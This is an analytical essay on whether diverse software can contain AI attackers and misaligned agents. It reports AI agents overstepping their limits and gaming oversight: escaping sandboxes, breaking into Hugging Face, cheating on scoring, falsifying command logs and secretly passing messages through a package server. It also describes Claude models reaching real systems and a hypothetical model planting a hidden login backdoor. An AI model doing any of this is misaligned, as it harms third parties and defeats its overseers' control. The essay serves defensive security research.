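Most benchmarks give an agent one to three tries at each task. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) instead ran four models 100 times each against one server with three deliberately weak services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Service outages cut short 39 of the Claude runs, which apparently explains all of that model's failures. These models are old and mostly small, so their success rates are weak evidence about current attackers.

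The variation between runs matters more. If runs are independent, an attacker whose agent succeeds 56 percent of the time has a 91 percent chance of getting in at least once in three tries. Even the Qwen model would have a 94 percent chance over ten tries. A low success rate therefore protects a variant only if failures have consequences for the attacker, such as an alarm or a block, or if the agent fails for a reason that doesn't change from run to run.

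When defenders test a variant with an AI attacker, a single failed attack is poor evidence that the variant is safe. The Qwen model failed to break into all three services on a wide-open server in 75 of 100 runs. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different sequences of steps in its 100 runs, which would make it hard to recognize the next attack from the last one.

Stronger models seem to exploit flaws more reliably. In *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three runs on the flaws it exploited. Cheng and colleagues also describe one flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time. A more reliable exploit causes fewer crashes that could alert the vendor.

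### Racing a system that keeps changing

No one seems to have published tests of AI agents attacking a moving-target defense. Ciocarlie and colleagues consider agents only as operators of such defenses.

The times in the other studies give a rough estimate of how often an attack would finish before the program changes, assuming, as in the earlier model, that the attacker starts at a random moment. An 18-minute attack, CVE-GENIE's average for a success, would finish before a daily change 99 percent of the time and before an hourly change 70 percent of the time. For a 50-minute attack, the average for GPT-5.5 in *ExploitGym*, the figures are 97 percent and 17 percent. Replacing a program daily is therefore much too slow, while replacing it hourly might help against the harder exploits, at least until agents get faster.

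A new memory layout wouldn't be enough to stop exploits like the 18 that passed Lee and Brumley's grader, so the hourly change would have to alter the program's logic. An AI system could write a new version of a small web service every hour, but there may not be enough time to test it properly. A defender could instead rotate through versions written and tested in advance. But an attacker could then prepare an exploit for one version and wait until it is running, and Mitchell found that rotation can backfire in this situation.

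The estimate also assumes that the attacker does all the work during the attack. An attacker who can get a copy of the current version can build the exploit elsewhere and then needs only seconds to deliver it. Attackers can break into easy targets quickly in any case. In Erdem's runs, the first successful break-in usually came within 15 to 30 seconds.

### Attackers can vary their code too

Security scanners often recognize malware by a signature, a known pattern of code. Cheap rewriting lets attackers change that pattern. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program repeatedly. Each working version cost 41 cents, or 73 cents when they told the model to avoid its earlier designs. That instruction made the versions different enough to confuse some of the software that sorts malware into families. Seven small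 models that run on an ordinary computer were far less useful to an attacker. The best produced working code for one part of the program in only 5 percent of attempts.

Yet a single signature caught every version that Claude wrote. The versions differed almost everywhere, but they all shared some code, which the signature matched. This is the circle mistake again, but here it helped the defender.

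## Incident reports: what diversity could do to contain misaligned agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the *ExploitGym* test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so they could cheat on tasks they had judged impossible.

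These were misaligned agents, AI systems using their tools to pursue something their operators did not want. A sandbox is supposed to confine them, but sandboxes are software and can have flaws. A developer may run thousands of identical sandboxes, so a flaw that lets an agent escape one may let agents escape all of them.

### An attacker who starts inside

An outside attacker who keeps crashing a server risks being blocked or setting off an alarm. An agent in a sandbox can often fail with no consequence beyond a bad test score, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task, such as trying to take down the program they were supposed to attack, so that other agents could learn from the result. Some agents looked for recruits that had little of their budget left and so had little to lose.

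A private variant also provides little secrecy against an attacker running inside it. An agent can read local files, list the installed programs and check their version numbers. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even if every run got a new sandbox, the agent would have hours to study it.

Sharing what they find may be the agents' largest advantage. Suppose that a sandbox has two layers and that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way through either. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them gets through both is about 0.12 percent. If they share what they find, the first agent through the outer layer can tell the other 1,199 how to follow, and all of them can work on the inner layer. The chance that the group gets through both is then about 49 percent. These figures are invented and assume that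 each attempt is independent, which overstates the agents' chances if a layer has no hole to find.

Finally, a developer that uses AI to write its own software may have the confined model, or an earlier version of it, write parts of the sandbox, which an ordinary attacker doesn't get to do.

### Which layers could differ

A typical sandbox for AI agents has several layers, and some are easier to vary than others.

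| Layer | What it does | What could differ | What might stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Limits the files and programs an agent can reach | The container software | The operating system kernel underneath |
| Virtual machine | Gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel | The program that simulates the computer | The processor and the management tools |
| Network controls | Block connections to unapproved addresses | The firewall program | The list of approved addresses |
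| Supporting services | Supply software packages or saved web pages | The server program | What the service allows agents to do |
| Credentials and permissions | Decide who may do what | The keys, which can be unique to each sandbox | A rule that allows too much |
| Monitoring | Looks for suspicious actions | The model or rules that do the looking | The records they examine |

A defender could give different sandboxes different versions of a layer, or put two different products one behind the other. Neither requires AI rewriting, because several virtual-machine programs and firewalls already exist and have had years of testing. AI rewriting is more plausible for small custom parts, such as a service that hands out approved software packages, which is where the trouble started in OpenAI's case.

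### A shared package server

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection. To install software, agents fetched packages through Artifactory, a JFrog server program that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Many sandboxes shared the same Artifactory server and credential.

The first failure was in permissions. In May, during training, agents began leaving files on the server as notes to one another, which required no software flaw. In July, after OpenAI had restricted the server, the agents put their messages in folder names, which METR notes took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. A differently written package server with the same features would probably have carried messages too. Giving each sandbox its own server would have closed this channel, even if all the servers had run identical code.

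According to OpenAI, agents became administrators on June 26 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials. The company noticed after the server stopped working on July 4. It rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credential from new work and blocked the vulnerable paths. The new server came online early on July 6. Three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed, but less than 47 hours after it started, agents had reached the internet by exploiting another unknown flaw.

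A different package server would have helped here, at least briefly, because an exploit for Artifactory would have failed on it. But the agents were good at finding new flaws. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding nine previously unknown vulnerabilities in copies of Artifactory that customers run themselves. Another full-featured server might have had just as many. A much simpler server that could only hand out files from an approved list would have offered less to attack. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from these sandboxes.

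The package server also gave an agent a way around network controls that worked. On July 9, the agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then sent its request through Artifactory, which could connect. A second brand of firewall wouldn't have helped if both firewalls trusted the package server.

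The clearest case for using a different component came on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face. Agents saw that their machine ran a version of the Linux kernel with a publicly known flaw, downloaded an exploit and adapted it until it worked. This gave them control of one of OpenAI's research machines. A layer with a different kernel would have stopped that exploit, but so would patching the flaw beforehand.

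On the same day, agents using a different model found a signing key and related code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. The key let them create valid administrator credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need to keep malware on the server. Rewriting the server's software without changing the key would not have changed their access.

### Forty-one machines at Hugging Face

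The Hugging Face incident involved both exposed credentials and software flaws. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents then uploaded datasets designed to exploit flaws in the programs that process them. OpenAI reports that the agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

This looks like a monoculture, with one exploit working on machine after machine. If the 41 machines had used different programs to read datasets, the exploit might have worked on only a few. But that would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because agents used credentials and excessive permissions on the machines they had already entered to move further into the company's systems. They went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together)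 in under 13 hours.

Tight permissions did stop some of the agents. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials and tried to read the cluster's secrets, but the cluster denied the request. The machine had already run the agent's code, so its own software had failed, but the limits on its credentials protected the secrets.

### How Claude models reached real systems

In September, Anthropic reported on four Claude incidents in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude didn't need to break through a layer of defense, so using differently written sandboxes would not have contained it if they all had the same mistake.

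The outcome then depended on the defenses of the organizations it reached. The table draws on Anthropic's September report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and, for the earliest model, Infosecurity Magazine.

| Model | How it got into a real system | What failed there | Would different software have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Used a password it found in a file | Credentials | No |
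| Claude Opus 4.7 | Exploited basic weaknesses at a company with the same name as its fictional target | Probably weak passwords or services that required no login | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them | Permissions and credentials | Probably not, because those systems were willing to run the package |
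| Internal research model | Used credentials on an exposed page and a flaw in how a website passed text to its database | Configuration and a software flaw | Possibly at that company |

The research model's case also shows why protecting one target may not be enough. The model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into this one. Without the database flaw, it might have moved on to the next.

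Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents, so the Claude cases provide little evidence about groups of agents that share exploits.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of milder behavior, all with minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which a different program might have prevented. In another, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and nothing blocked it. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, a failure of permissions.

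In the fourth kind, which involved Claude's own confinement, Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages for it. A differently written tool might have handled shortened addresses better, or it might have had the same flaw. The other Claude cases offer even less reason to vary a layer of the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The company searched recent tests in its own sandboxes and found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside systems. Checking configurations therefore looks more urgent for Anthropic than varying code.

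### What the incidents say for diversity

The OpenAI agents provide better evidence that identical sandboxes are dangerous. Some of them developed a way to break out of their containers and falsify the record of the commands they had run. They packaged the method and posted it on the message board. METR found clear signs of its use in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7 percent. The uses it found were small tests, but one group's work had spread to dozens of other sandboxes. If those sandboxes had differed in the part the method exploited, the other agents would have had to adapt it, and some might have failed.

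Different versions could limit the spread of such a discovery. Suppose 1,200 sandboxes are divided equally among 20 versions of a layer, and only one version has a particular flaw. An exploit for it opens 60 sandboxes instead of 1,200. Yet if the agents in those 60 can reach the internet and still communicate with the rest, they can fetch files and pass on requests for everyone. The July agents did something similar when some of them took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and others then built shared tools for reaching the internet through it. One open sandbox can therefore be enough, and using 20 versions makes it more likely that at least one is open, as the earlier calculation with 20 servers showed.

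Putting different layers one behind the other avoids that problem, because an agent needs a flaw in each. OpenAI draws a similar lesson, calling for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" and arguing that agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. That is too optimistic if agents can keep their progress, because they can break the first layer, post the method and then start on the second. A second layer helps much more if a break in the first triggers an alarm and the defender shuts the agents down before they find the next flaw.

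On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Using differently written components can't make up for that decision.

OpenAI's later tests support having more than one layer, because they found holes in several parts of a sandbox that experts had just strengthened. In October, the company redesigned its training environment and had its strongest models attack it. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company had by then switched to a saved copy of the web for training its top models.

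The layers don't have to be rewrites of one another. OpenAI's August plan puts one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster, and it requires virtual machines for high-risk code. None of the listed changes involves keeping several versions of the same component. Separate controls can still share a flaw if they run the same code. A defender could reduce that risk by choosing products with different origins.

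### Where different layers fail together

Two firewalls from different companies are no better than one if an engineer gives both the same wrong list of approved addresses. The incidents suggest that layers often fail this way. To catch such an error, somebody has to try to get out of the finished sandbox. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before an exercise begins.

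AI-written layers may also share blind spots, since models tend to leave out the same protections when nobody asks for them. Even if the confined agent is the same model that wrote the layer, defenders can't count on it to overlook its own mistakes. Models can often name a weakness that they fail to avoid when writing code, and an agent that spends 20 hours looking for a way out does far more checking than it did when it wrote the program.

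New code adds new flaws, as vinext did, so a sandbox builder who replaces a well-tested virtual machine with an AI rewrite might easily make the sandbox less secure. Adding a second layer in front of the old machine is safer, as long as the new layer doesn't hold credentials or network permissions that an agent could steal.

Some remedies reduce the number of attacks instead of the number of flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 *ExploitGym* tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Excluding impossible tasks would have removed much of the motive to attack. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and surrounding software from its products made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before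 agents breached Hugging Face. Such changes are easier than maintaining 20 versions of a sandbox, though the estimates of their benefits are OpenAI's own and were made with hindsight.

There is no known controlled test of diversified agent sandboxes. A useful test would put the same agents in identical sandboxes and in varied ones, with the same number of layers and the same time limit. It would measure how many sandboxes the agents breached and how often they breached at least one, with and without a way for the agents to communicate.

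### If the model plants a flaw in every variant

So far, the flaws have been accidents, but a misaligned model that writes the variants could also plant one deliberately. Suppose a company asks it for 100 login programs, and the model makes each one accept any password if the user name is the same 30-character string. The programs may differ in language and structure, but the flaw overlap is 100 percent and the adaptation cost is zero for anyone who knows the string. Ordinary tests would almost never try that user name.

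The incident reports describe attacks on the software supply chain, but no clear case of a model hiding a flaw in software that its developer had asked it to write. One attack was Mythos 5's malicious package. In another, an OpenAI agent tricked Artifactory into storing the agent's files under the name of a trusted software image, a ready-made bundle from which new sandboxes start. OpenAI found no evidence that another sandbox ran those files. If one had, the agent could have gotten its code into that sandbox without attacking it directly.

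The kind of proof *Galápagos* requires would catch the secret user name, but it would also reject a variant that fixes the blank reset code. If a defender allows variants to change the logic, the proof can no longer distinguish a fix from a planted flaw, so someone has to write a separate rule about who may log in.

A defender might not be able to catch the model by watching for communication between its copies, because they might not need to communicate. Claude often gave Irregular the same "random" password in separate conversations. Copies of one model might likewise choose the same secret name without exchanging messages, although no one seems to have tested this.

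### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

Programmers have worried about untrustworthy tools for decades. The classic example, from Unix co-creator Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), also involves a login program.

Thompson first changed the source code of a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler. Thompson could then compile this version once, install the result, and delete both changes from the source. Every later compiler built with the installed one would still contain them, but a reviewer could read the complete source code of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong.

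David A. Wheeler showed how a second compiler can expose the trick. Wheeler published the method, called diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. The check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a different, trusted compiler. The result should do what the source code describes, but its machine code will differ from the suspect's because another compiler produced it.
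2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

An untampered compiler and the program from step 1 are built from the same source code, so they should translate it into identical files. Thompson's compiler would contain instructions that the new file lacks. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a date that the compiler writes into each file, so the defender has to remove such differences first. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one in which this kind of attack had been deliberately planted.

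The trusted compiler can have many ordinary bugs, as long as it compiles this source code correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in a compatible way. This is a strong reason to use tools of different origins, and a company that builds its sandboxes from source code could apply the method directly to its compilers.

This method doesn't work directly on AI models that write programs. Two uncompromised compilers can be made to produce identical files because the source code determines what the compiler under test should produce. But uncompromised models will write different programs for the same request, so comparing their output bit by bit can't show whether a model has been compromised. The method also checks only that a compiled file matches its source, so it would miss the secret user name if a model wrote it into the source code.

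A defender can apply the idea by comparing behavior, as in N-version programming. If models from two developers each write the login program and the company admits a visitor only when both versions accept the login, the secret name fails and the disagreement raises an alarm, even though no test found the name. With three versions and a majority vote, each version must come from a separate source, because two versions written by the same model could outvote the third.

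This protection depends on how independent the models are. Two models that learned from the same poisoned data, or one that learned from the other's output, could share the hidden behavior. Using models from different companies doesn't rule this out, and models with no publicly known connection have made the same mistakes in other tests. The software that compares the two answers also needs protection, since an agent that controls it can ignore the disagreement.

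Independent reviewers can help without knowing whether a flaw was deliberate. If a model planted the blank reset code, it would look exactly like an honest oversight, and the fix would be the same. But reviewers have limited time, and a dishonest model could hide something in any of a hundred variants. If there were only two versions, from different sources, reviewers could spend 50 times as long on each.
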